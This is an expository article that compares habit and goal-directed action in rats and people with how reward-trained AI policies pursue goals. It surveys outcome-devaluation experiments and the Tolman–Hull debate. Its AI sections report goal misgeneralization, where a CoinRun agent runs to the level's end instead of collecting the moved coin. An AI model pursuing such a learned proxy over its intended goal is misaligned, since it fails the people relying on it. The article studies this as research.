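# Outcome-insensitive habits as a model for how trained AI policies pursue goals

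## Habits, goals and trained policies

In the psychology of learning, a habit is an action triggered by the situation in which an animal learned it, regardless of how much the animal now values the outcome. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it expects a certain outcome and currently values that outcome. Psychologists drew this distinction to explain the behaviour of rats and people, but it may also apply to artificial intelligence. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding some of their actions, and such a system may keep repeating actions that once earned reward even after they stop serving any purpose.

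A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets over many sessions. An experimenter then gives it pellets away from the lever and pairs them with an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. Afterward, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that a rat pressing out of habit keeps pressing, even though it would reject the pellet if offered one.

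In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game with obstacles, enemies and one coin per level. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program still skilfully reached the right-hand end, usually without collecting the coin.

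Reward shaped both behaviours, and both continued after the reason for rewarding them had gone. The proposed parallel is that reward can teach a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations without teaching pursuit of the result that the reward was for. The cases differ in that the pellet lost its value, whereas the coin kept its value but running to the end of the level no longer reached it. The rat had also not been taught that the lever no longer produced pellets.

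### Belief, desire and habit

That difference corresponds to the two conditions in the standard definition of goal-directed action: a belief that the action causes the outcome, and a current desire for the outcome. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test along these lines in 1990 and defended it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that nobody should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that such a belief and desire combined rationally to produce it.

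Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, state the same two conditions as measurable sensitivities. Experimenters can change the causal relation between an action and its consequence, or they can change the value of the consequence. They usually change the value through outcome devaluation, which means making an outcome worthless after an action has been trained with it, to see whether the action declines. An action that responds to both changes counts as goal-directed.

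The devaluation test has to take place in extinction, meaning that no pellets are delivered, so that the rat's behaviour can reflect only what it learned before the test. If pellets were delivered, the rat would get a disgusting one after each press and could learn on the spot to stop. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that even heavily practised actions adjust quickly under that kind of feedback.

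The usual explanation for an action that fails the test is a stimulus-response association, a learned link from a situation directly to an action, with no representation of the outcome. The rat may have learned that the pellets are foul, but that knowledge plays no part in triggering the press.

A failed test is weaker evidence for habit than it looks. Balleine and Dezfouli note that an animal might also fail to adjust because it is confused or forgetful, or has trouble connecting what it expects with what it wants. The experimenter may also have failed to change the desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that work for sugar solution while hungry. Making them thirsty instead should change how much they want the solution, but their behaviour changes only if they have previously had the chance to consume both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who skipped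 that step would see no change and wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about experiments on people, where a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

Some behaviour is neither goal-directed nor a habit. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal predicts food. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. When food no longer followed the signal, the pigeon eventually stopped pecking. The food then returned and the pecking resumed, a cycle that occurred twice in 40 trials. The pecking was not goal-directed, because no sensible combination of belief and desire produces this pattern. It was also not a habit, because it was a reflex to a signal for food and did not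 depend on reward for pecking.

### The everyday sense of the word

In ordinary speech, a habit is something a person does often, quickly and without much thought. Such habits can also meet the technical definition. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the story of a professor who heads for the entrance he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. His habit persists despite what he knows, much as the rat's does. But someone who runs every morning and would stop as soon as a doctor advised against it has a habit only in the everyday sense, because the technical definition counts that running as goal-directed.

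Researchers use "habit" in both ways. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes health psychologists who ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, and skill researchers who measure how fast people perform it. The devaluation test is attractive partly because neither of these methods gives a clear threshold at which a goal-directed action becomes a habit. The measures may not track a common trait. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) ran six laboratory tasks meant to measure habitual behaviour. They found no evidence that the tasks overlapped, and no association with the habits that participants reported in daily life.

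Researchers disagree even about the technical definition of habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) introduces a collection of articles in which some contributors explain habits by stored values of actions or by memories of recent episodes, and others treat them as part of a single goal-driven system. The stimulus-response account remains standard, and it transfers most easily to machines because the everyday marks of habit mean little there. The CoinRun program performs the same computation for every move, so its actions can't be divided into quick, effortless ones and slow, deliberate ones.

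### What training changes in a machine

The CoinRun program is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. It takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a move. A function like this, which maps what an agent observes to what it does, is called a policy. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) write a policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

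Reinforcement learning produced this policy. The program plays, the game returns a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. In CoinRun, the reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The reward usually goes to the training algorithm and not to the policy, and the CoinRun network received only pixels as input. After training, developers typically fix the weights and put the system to use, which is called deployment. Situations of a kind that training did not include are out of distribution, such as levels with the coin in a new place for this program.

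Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start differently. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes the process. Developers first adjust the network's weights until it is good at predicting the next word across a large part of all the text that people have published. They then fine-tune it, either on examples of a behaviour or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In some of this training, the model now takes many actions in a software environment, and the reward depends on the outcome of the whole episode.

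A language model also has a context: the text currently before it, such as an instruction, a conversation or a record of its own recent actions. A new conversation clears the context but doesn't change the weights. In a devaluation test, an experimenter can retrain the model with the outcome's reward set to zero, which changes the weights, or tell it that the outcome is now worthless, which changes the context. Schulz and Scheuber propose both methods. The second isn't available for the CoinRun program.

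Reinforcement learning has its own version of the contrast between habits and goals, the distinction between model-free and model-based control. "Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model. Under model-based control, the agent predicts what each action would lead to and evaluates those outcomes when it chooses. In model-free learning, the agent builds up action values or action tendencies from past reward, then uses them to choose without predicting what each action would lead to. Carvalho and colleagues write an action value as Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less.

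Suppose the left arm of a two-armed maze has always given a reward of 10 and the right arm 4, but the food on the left has now spoiled and is worth 0. A model-based agent that learns of the spoilage while away from the maze predicts that turning left leads to spoiled food, values that at 0, and turns right on its next run. A model-free agent still has a value of 10 stored for turning left. If each visit moves the stored value halfway towards the latest reward, the value drops to 5 after one trip and 2.5 after a second, and the agent switches because 2.5 is less than 4. The delay depends on how fast the agent learns. If learning is off, as it is for a policy with fixed weights, the stored value never drops and the agent keeps turning left indefinitely.

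Model-free learning matches habit only loosely, though many studies treat it as the mathematical form of habit. Melnikoff and colleagues observe that a model-free learner keeps a record of past reward values, whereas a stimulus-response habit links a cue to an action without storing any value. Watson and colleagues report an argument that model-free choices belong with goal-directed behaviour because value drives them. Neither model-free learning nor habit involves predicting the outcome at the moment of choice, and this shared feature is the one that matters for devaluation.

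### The argument from habits

With these terms in place, the case for expecting habits in trained machines comes down to four steps.

1. Reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action.
2. What reward strengthens need not include any representation of the outcome.
3. Developers train AI policies by a process of this kind.
4. So trained policies may keep acting as before when the outcome no longer matters.

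The first premise is a version of the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated over a century ago. As Bouton summarises it, a reward strengthens the association between a situation and the response that produced the reward. For animals and people, the relevant evidence comes from experiments that vary reward and repetition separately. Using this method, Nebe and colleagues found that choosing an option more often made the choice more habitual, which suggests that habits may form without external reward. For machines, engineers don't have to infer the rule from behaviour, because they write the training algorithm and can see from it how a reward changes the weights.

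Devaluation experiments bear most directly on the second premise, along with studies in which damage to one brain region removes goal-directed control and damage to a neighbouring region removes habit. The premise includes the words "need not" because training by reward can teach an animal about outcomes, but sometimes doesn't. Rats often press less once the pellet has become disgusting, and Bouton takes this as evidence that they learned what the lever produces.

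Support for the third premise has to come from comparing training algorithms with what psychologists know about animal learning. This is easy for the CoinRun program, which was trained entirely by reward. It is harder for language models, because much of what their weights contain comes from next-word prediction, which involves no reward for acting. A behaviour that looks like a product of reward may have come from the text instead. Knowing how a policy was trained is also not enough to know what it computes, since a model-free algorithm can in principle produce a network that predicts outcomes internally. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

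The fourth step is a prediction about behaviour, and performance in training cannot test it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI agents, describes two hypothetical programs that must each fix a bug so that code passes a set of tests. One hard-codes the right answers for the failing cases. The other identifies the broader class of bug and repairs the algorithm. Both pass every test. Heyes and Dickinson had made much the same point about animals. They argued that evolution fits behaviour to an animal's natural surroundings, so even behaviour without a goal will look rational there. To tell the two apart, an observer has to study the animal where the usual relations between action and outcome no longer hold.

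For machines, that means changing the situation after training. Moving the coin in CoinRun is one such change, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication. Researchers can also examine the inside of a network more easily than a rat's brain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its experiments begin with ordinary capability tests, because an agent that keeps missing its goal may simply be unable to reach it. They then alter a grid world without making the task easier or harder, to see whether the agent's behaviour holds up. Finally, they use probes, simple decoders trained on a network's internal activity, to check whether that activity contains information about the goal.

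## The outcome devaluation experiments

Most of the evidence that reward can strengthen an action without any representation of its outcome comes from rats in operant chambers, which are small boxes with a lever and a food tray. Early devaluation tests on these rats produced opposite results, and researchers still disagree about when habits form.

### The procedure and its controls

Devaluation begins once the rat presses steadily. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave each rat 15 minutes with one food and then injected it with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. On the alternate day the rat ate a different food and received a harmless saline injection. The researchers ran this two-day cycle five times. The levers stayed out of reach throughout, because a rat that fell ill after pressing could learn to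 avoid the lever itself. A later drop in pressing would then not show what the rat expected the lever to produce.

The rats then get the lever back for the extinction test. They might press less because the injections left them weak or wary, rather than because they value the pellets less. Control rats therefore get the same pellets and injections, but unpaired. Bouton describes giving them on separate days. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) instead delayed the control group's injection by six hours. Control rats have been just as ill but have little reason to associate the illness with the food.

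Another problem is that a rat with an aversion to a food it ate in the chamber may come to dislike the chamber itself, and press less without remembering what the lever did. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by adding a second food, which arrived whether or not the rat pressed. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group to the free food. Both groups now disliked a food they had eaten in the chamber, but only the experimental group disliked the food the lever produced.

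The extinction test withholds food so that rats can't learn from it during the test, but experimenters often restore the food afterwards to check the devaluation. When Balleine and colleagues restored the sucrose, devalued and control rats started at similar rates, but the devalued rats then slowed during the session. If a rat presses throughout extinction but slows once the pellets return, the pellets had lost their value.

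That check mattered in 1980, when Adams reported that devaluation had no effect on pressing. His rats pressed for sucrose pellets, acquired an aversion to them, and then pressed in extinction as much as the controls did. They ate far less of the sucrose, and their pressing fell sharply once it earned sucrose again, so the aversion had worked. Adams then tried a box with two distinctive chambers, where pressing earned sucrose in one and ordinary food pellets in the other. After acquiring an aversion to sucrose, the rats neither pressed less in the sucrose chamber nor avoided it.

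The experiments with Dickinson a year later had the opposite result. In one, hungry rats received the earned food and the free food on separate days; in the other, the two foods alternated within each session. In both, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less in extinction than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests with food restored confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had evidently learned what the lever produced and used that knowledge.

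### Why schedule and training length might matter

The rats in the 1980 experiments had worked on variable-interval schedules, where the first press after a delay earns a pellet. The delay varies around an average, and presses before it ends earn nothing. On a ratio schedule, a pellet arrives after a certain number of presses, however long they take. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the two schedules in 1983 and found that devaluation reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training, which may explain the 1980 result.

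Adams (1982) found that the amount of training also matters. As De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, moderately trained rats press less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. Bouton estimates that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit when the lever is always available.

To explain both effects, Dickinson proposed that animals learn that an action causes an outcome by experiencing a correlation between how fast they act and how much they receive. If a rat gets a pellet for every tenth press, doubling its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its pellets from two a minute to four. If a pellet instead becomes available every 30 seconds on average, the rat gets close to two a minute at either rate, so interval schedules provide a weak correlation. Long training weakens it further,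 because a rat that always presses at the same rate hardly ever finds out that pressing less would bring less food.

Bouton notes that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether this is what turns an action into a habit during long practice. His own laboratory trained rats to press a lever on an interval schedule that delivered pellets only during a 30-second tone. The rats stopped pressing when the tone ended, so pressing and pellets remained correlated. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the pellets had lost their value, which fits Dickinson's account.

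But only about half of the tones had brought a pellet. When the researchers arranged for every 30-second tone to bring at least one, while matching the number of rewarded presses, the rats did form a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. But when the signal to press was the lever sliding into the chamber, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was predictable, and Bouton has no complete explanation for that.

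### Incentive learning

Dickinson and Balleine argued that the rat comes to dislike the pellet in two steps. The illness leaves a latent aversion, and the rat discovers the food's new value only when it tastes the food again. They call this discovery incentive learning. It also explains why the hungry rats in the earlier example had to taste the sugar solution while thirsty before a change from hunger to thirst could affect their pressing.

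In experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then became ill. Only rats that tasted the sucrose again before the extinction test pressed less for it. In 1992, Robert Rescorla got a different result with rats that pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. Pairing one food with illness just once reduced the action that earned that food, even though the rats had not tasted it again.

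Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how close the action was to the food. In their own earlier chambers, a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the sucrose, whereas Rescorla's chambers had no panel. They therefore trained 16 rats on an explicit sequence of two actions. Pairing the sucrose with illness once reduced the second action but not the first. In a follow-up experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again.

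The effect also works in the other direction. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats that had free access to water to press for a flavoured sugar or starch-based solution, and then made some of them thirsty. In extinction, the thirsty rats pressed more only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. When the solution returned, thirsty rats pressed fast whether or not they had that experience. The rats without it had wanted the solution in the ordinary sense, but had not yet learned how much it was worth to them when thirsty.

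A rat can therefore fail a devaluation test because its estimate of the outcome's value is out of date, even though it knows what the lever produces. This makes the effect of long training harder to interpret. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports experiments in which rats learned to press for food while hungry and later ate some of it when they were not hungry. This experience reduced pressing after moderate training but not after extended training, as if pressing had become a habit. In a second experiment, the resistance depended on the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing. When the researchers gave overtrained rats more of the food while they were not hungry, their pressing fell.

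Those rats were still keeping track of the outcome. They had a lot of evidence that the pellets were good, and a little contrary experience did not outweigh it. This explanation is less convincing when food is repeatedly paired with lithium chloride, because each new meal gives the rat another taste of the food it now dislikes.

### Heavily trained animals that stay sensitive

Long training often fails to produce a habit. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe a classic experiment in which rats practised two actions extensively, each for its own food. After the rats developed an aversion to one food, they cut back on the action that produced it. Dickinson's account predicts something like this, because a rat busy with one action regularly experiences not performing the other and not getting the food it produces.

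Other cases are more extreme. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes 44 rats that pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less when they had just had alcohol than when they had just had sucrose. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the reverse of the usual order, with rats insensitive to devaluation after two and eight sessions but sensitive after sixteen. Having two actions does not guarantee flexibility. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, Bar Or and Klavir (2021) trained mice with two levers and two rewards, and found that an extensively practised action became insensitive to devaluation.

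The experiments by Hu and colleagues show how hard it is to isolate what causes a habit. Their rats alternated between two levers over 15 training sessions. One group could earn a reward every 15 seconds on average, collected about 1,400 in total, and did not reduce its pressing after devaluation. Another group could earn one only every 90 seconds, collected about 470, and did reduce it. The total number of rewards does not explain this difference by itself. When the researchers changed the length of the training periods so that the slower schedule yielded about 1,400 rewards and the faster one about 470, both groups reduced their pressing after devaluation.

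Researchers describe this evidence differently. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) calls the effect of training length in animals widely replicated, whereas Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals?*, mention recent failures to replicate it in animals as well. Both could be right, because the effect seems fairly dependable when a rat has one lever, one food and an interval schedule, but much less so in other setups. Long training alone is therefore not a good reason to expect habits in a machine.

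### Experiments on people

For years, the only experiment showing that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation came from Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips when particular images appeared on a screen. One group trained for a day and the other for three days. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. When tested in extinction, with key presses no longer earning snacks, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

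De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments with larger samples to try to produce such an effect. Three used other tasks, and two were close replications in New York and Amsterdam.

| Experiment by de Wit and colleagues | Participants | How the outcome lost its value | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | Disconnecting one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | Removing one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
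| Earning coins | 43 | Announcing that some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | Eating one snack until full | 1 or 3 days (on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses) |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | Eating one snack until full | 1 or 3 days (on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses) |

Devaluation reduced responding in all five experiments, and longer training did not reliably weaken this effect in any. In the shock experiment, responses to the devalued cue fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the cue that still signalled a threat. The noise experiment came closest to showing a training effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In the New York replication, the data were about four times more probable if training length did not affect sensitivity than if it did.

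De Wit and colleagues interpret these null results cautiously. Participants kept responding somewhat for devalued outcomes, especially snacks, as they would out of habit, but the amount did not depend on training. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. In one diary study, everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254. The original participants had trained inside a noisy brain scanner, and stress may have encouraged habits.

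The timing of an instruction could also explain the 2009 result. At the start of their first day, participants were told they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group heard this shortly before the test, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect the timing is a minor detail, but it means the original groups differed in more than practice.

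Two later replications, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training length. But most participants in both training groups hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day. If so, three days of training made no difference because the habits were already near full strength after one day.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of those participants still wanted the food. A person who is full may want snacks for later, think that a high score is the point of the experiment, or be bored. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and devalued one by announcing that participants would now lose money for collecting it. Of 107 participants, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three.

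Training length again made no difference to the average effect of devaluation. A statistical grouping placed 71 people in a clearly sensitive cluster and 36 in a less sensitive one, though most of the 36 had also adjusted to some degree. The sensitive cluster contained 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one, the opposite of what we would expect if habits become more common with practice. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the longer-trained group was less confused by the announcement.

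They also compared behaviour with how much people said they liked each outcome after the announcement. The less the devaluation changed a person's preferences, the less their behaviour changed (a correlation of 0.32). A reanalysis of the two snack replications found the same relation, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Changes in hunger did not predict behaviour.

These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but not necessarily all of them. The switch to money also changed more than the strength of the devaluation. De Wit and colleagues had worried that announcing a new value, as they did in their own coin experiment, encourages people to think the task through, which could hide a habit. Still, the finding undermines the claim that most people in the snack experiments had formed habits within a day.

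Time pressure may reveal hidden habits. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Those with more practice leaned towards the heavily practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely disappeared at around two and a half to three seconds. This supports the idea that practice builds a habit which people usually override, although the experiment was not a devaluation test. Time pressure alone is not always enough to reveal a habit. The Amsterdam participants also took a rapid test, and they almost never responded for the devalued snack after one or three days of training.

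*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) does report producing habits through longer training. It attributes the earlier failures to training that was too short, too concentrated and too unlike daily life.

### Inferring a habit from an absent effect

A drop in pressing is good evidence of goal-directed control if control conditions rule out illness and a general dislike of the chamber. If pressing doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence of habit, because the rat may still want the food. This is possible even after lithium chloride treatment. Eder and Dignath point out that a rat may start refusing the food before the aversion is complete. They also warn against treating every remaining press as habitual, since an animal may press a lever that no longer delivers food to see whether the food will return.

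Some designs make the inference much safer. In Bouton's tone experiments, rats with predictable and unpredictable rewards went through the same devaluation, but only those with unpredictable rewards pressed less. A devaluation too weak in all the rats could not produce that difference. In human studies, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking whether the devaluation worked for each participant, because average liking for a food can fall sharply while some individuals still want it.

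Even a well-controlled insensitive result doesn't establish that the habit is strong. De Wit and colleagues observe that the test defines habit and goal-directed control each as the absence of the other, so an action may persist because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which researchers took as a sign of excessive habit. One such study, however, points to weak goal-directed control, because the patients' failures correlated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome and not with their knowledge of which response went with which cue.

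The case for habit is stronger with positive evidence that the situation triggers the action. Eder and Dignath argue that an ideal test would show sensitivity to context as well as insensitivity to the outcome. Bouton reports such sensitivity to context in rats, whose habitual pressing weakens when they move to a different chamber. Brain lesions also provide positive evidence.

An animal whose behavior is insensitive to devaluation may still have its knowledge of the outcome. Bouton found that unexpected food or a change of context can make a habitual action goal-directed again. He concluded that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control in a particular context without erasing it.

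## Tolman and Hull on what reinforcement teaches

An animal that can act out of habit while still knowing what its action produces must have learned two different things in training. From the 1930s to the 1950s, psychologists argued over which of them reward teaches. Clark Hull, building on Thorndike, held that reward strengthens an association between a stimulus and a response. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what leads to what, and that reward has more effect on whether they use this knowledge than on whether they acquire it. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman was continuing a dispute within behaviourism, the school that restricted psychology to observable behaviour, though many later writers credit him with abandoning it.

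### Habit strength multiplied by drive

Hull thought food strengthens an association because it reduces a need. If a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and eats, its hunger falls, and the tone becomes more likely to evoke the press. Hull distrusted talk of purposes in animals. He advised psychologists to imagine the animal as a self-maintaining robot, built from materials as unlike themselves as possible (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*).

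In 1943, Hull expressed the theory as a formula. Without his subscripts, it reads:

E = H × D

E is reaction potential, or how strongly a situation tends to evoke a response. H is habit strength, the strength of the learned association. D is drive, a state of need such as hunger. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), has habit strength grow with the number of reinforced trials, N:

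H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.03, habit strength is about 0.5 after 10 reinforced trials, 0.75 after 20 and 0.999 after 100, so each reward adds less than the one before. Drive rises with time since the last meal, peaks at around 59 hours and then falls as starvation weakens the animal.

Because the terms multiply, a well-trained rat with no drive does nothing, and a hungry rat with no training has no learned response to make. The formula contains no term for what the rat expects the response to produce. A rat that has come to dislike its pellets is still hungry and has made the same number of rewarded presses, so the formula predicts that it will keep pressing. This prediction is correct for habitual rats but wrong for the rats Adams and Dickinson tested in 1981.

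### Expectations and maps

Tolman thought that a rat in a maze learns how the stimuli there relate to one another, such as which corner leads to which alley and which alley leads to food. Goodman describes these as stimulus-stimulus associations, which together make up an expectation about the maze. The rat uses this expectation to choose its route. In 1948, Tolman called larger structures of these associations cognitive maps and argued that they let animals take shortcuts and find the goal from new starting points.

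Some of the evidence for cognitive maps is weaker than its fame suggests. In the sunburst maze, Tolman and colleagues trained rats on an indirect route to food, then blocked it and opened new paths in many directions to see whether the rats would choose one pointing towards the food. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* argues that textbooks wrongly present the result as settled and leave out the follow-up studies. It also cites researchers who would abandon the idea of cognitive maps altogether.

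Tolman thought that some maps were narrow "strip-maps", which cover one route and are little use once the starting point changes. He listed four conditions that produce them: brain damage, too few landmarks, too many repetitions of the original path, and very strong motivation or frustration. A heavily trained rat with a strip-map would look much like one acting from habit, so Tolman's theory also allowed for inflexible behaviour.

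### Latent learning

The two theories make different predictions about a rat that explores a maze without finding food. If reward is what strengthens associations, as Hull held, the rat should learn very little. If Tolman is right, the rat may learn the layout but not show it until it has a reason to reach the end.

Hugh Blodgett ran the first well-known test in 1929, with hungry rats that each made one trip a day through a maze. One group found food at the end every day. A second found none for the first six days, and a third found none for the first two. Until they found food, the rats in the second and third groups kept making many wrong turns. Soon afterward, their errors dropped sharply, much faster than the first group's had.

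Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the test in 1930 with a maze of 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, after a single rewarded trip, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. Under Hull's formula, one reinforced trial should not reduce errors so much. The obvious explanation is that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days.

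However, the rats that never found food also improved a little. They may have found leaving the maze rewarding, since the experimenters returned them to their home cages and fed them later. If so, their early trips included some reinforcement.

### Incentive and anticipatory goal responses

Hull's 1943 theory had treated a large reward as a way of building a stronger habit, which takes many trials. By 1949, he had moved the size of the reward into a separate term, incentive motivation, or K:

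E = D × V × K × J × H

K rises with the weight of food given as reinforcement. V reflects the intensity of the stimulus, and J shrinks as the delay before the reward grows.

The new term allows performance to change suddenly while habit strength stays the same. Suppose minor rewards during exploration have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.5 and a blind alley 0.3, and that D, V and J are all 1. If K is 0.1 before the rat finds food, the two reaction potentials are 0.05 and 0.03. Hull also assumed that reaction potentials fluctuate from moment to moment and that the rat makes whichever response has the highest potential at that moment. With a gap of 0.02, the rat will often turn the wrong way. If food raises K to 0.9, the potentials become 0.45 and 0.27. The gap is now 0.18, so the rat makes the correct turn much more often.

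Hull and his colleague Kenneth Spence used the anticipatory goal response to explain how food at the end of a maze can affect a turn at the beginning. A rat chews and salivates when it eats in the goal box, and some of these responses become conditioned to the sights and smells of the box. Similar stimuli earlier in the maze then evoke a faint version of them. The faint chewing produces sensations that motivate the rat and can become linked to particular turns. The rat behaves as if it expected food, although the theory includes only stimuli and responses.

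Spence later went further and proposed that a habit grows each time the response occurs in the situation, whether or not reward follows. In his account, reward affects performance by adding incentive. This view of reward was close to Tolman's, and the two still disagreed mostly about whether the animal learns responses or relations between stimuli.

Spence also had evidence against latent learning. In 1946, he and Ronald Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water in one arm and, for one group only, food in the other. When the rats were later hungry, both groups kept going to the water arm, and the rats that had encountered food were no quicker to switch to the other arm. In other experiments, rats that explored while neither hungry nor thirsty did better. What a rat learns about a maze may therefore depend on what it is looking for at the time.

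### Place and response in the cross-maze

In 1946, Tolman's laboratory built a cross-shaped maze to test the theories against each other. Rats started from the north arm on some trials and the south arm on others. For one group, the food was always in the same place, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the second group, the food moved so that the same turn always reached it. Goodman reports that the first group learned much faster, and Tolman's team concluded that learning a place is simpler and more primitive than learning a turn.

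Blodgett and McCutchan found the opposite with a maze that rats could solve by either strategy. The rats always started in one arm and found food in another, and the only landmark was a reflective disc. When the researchers moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats still made their usual turn. Later versions of the test surround the maze with many landmarks and start the rat from the opposite arm. Researchers classify a rat that repeats its old turn as a response learner and one that heads for the old food location as a place learner.

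Results over the following decade depended heavily on the set-up. Rich surroundings favoured place learning, while bare ones favoured response learning. Goodman also reports later findings that place learning is faster when trials are 30 seconds apart, and response learning when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart. Stress also makes rats more likely to repeat a turn. In 1957, the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are neither place learners nor response learners by nature and use whatever relevant cues they have. He thought it would be fruitless to run more experiments to settle the question, and interest soon faded.

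Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, showed that both kinds of learning occur in the same rat. They gave rats four trials a day from the same starting arm and tested them from the opposite arm on days 8 and 16. Untreated rats went to the old food location on day 8 but repeated their old turn on day 16.

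The researchers temporarily silenced part of the brain in other rats just before each test. Rats with the caudate nucleus silenced went to the old location on both day 8 and day 16, so they still had the map on day 16, even though it no longer controlled the behaviour of untreated rats. Rats with the hippocampus silenced showed no preference on day 8 and repeated the turn on day 16.

This shift does not happen in every maze. Goodman cites experiments in which rats swam to a platform, and some of them repeated a turn at first and switched to place learning with more practice. Even so, the land-maze result resembles the effect of long training on lever pressing.

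Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, tested the connection directly by combining the maze with outcome devaluation. They trained rats to find chocolate pellets and tested 24 of them from the opposite arm, once after a meal of ordinary food and once after a meal of the pellets. After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old location and 10 repeated their turn. After pellets, only 6 went to the old location and 18 repeated their turn. Going to the old location therefore depended on wanting the pellets, but repeating the turn apparently did not.

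Another reading is that all the rats knew where the pellets had been and avoided that arm once they had eaten their fill of pellets. Kosaki and colleagues consider this unlikely, because rats relying entirely on this knowledge should have strongly preferred the old location when they still wanted the pellets. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus mostly repeated their turn whether or not they had eaten pellets first, which supports the link between turning and habit.

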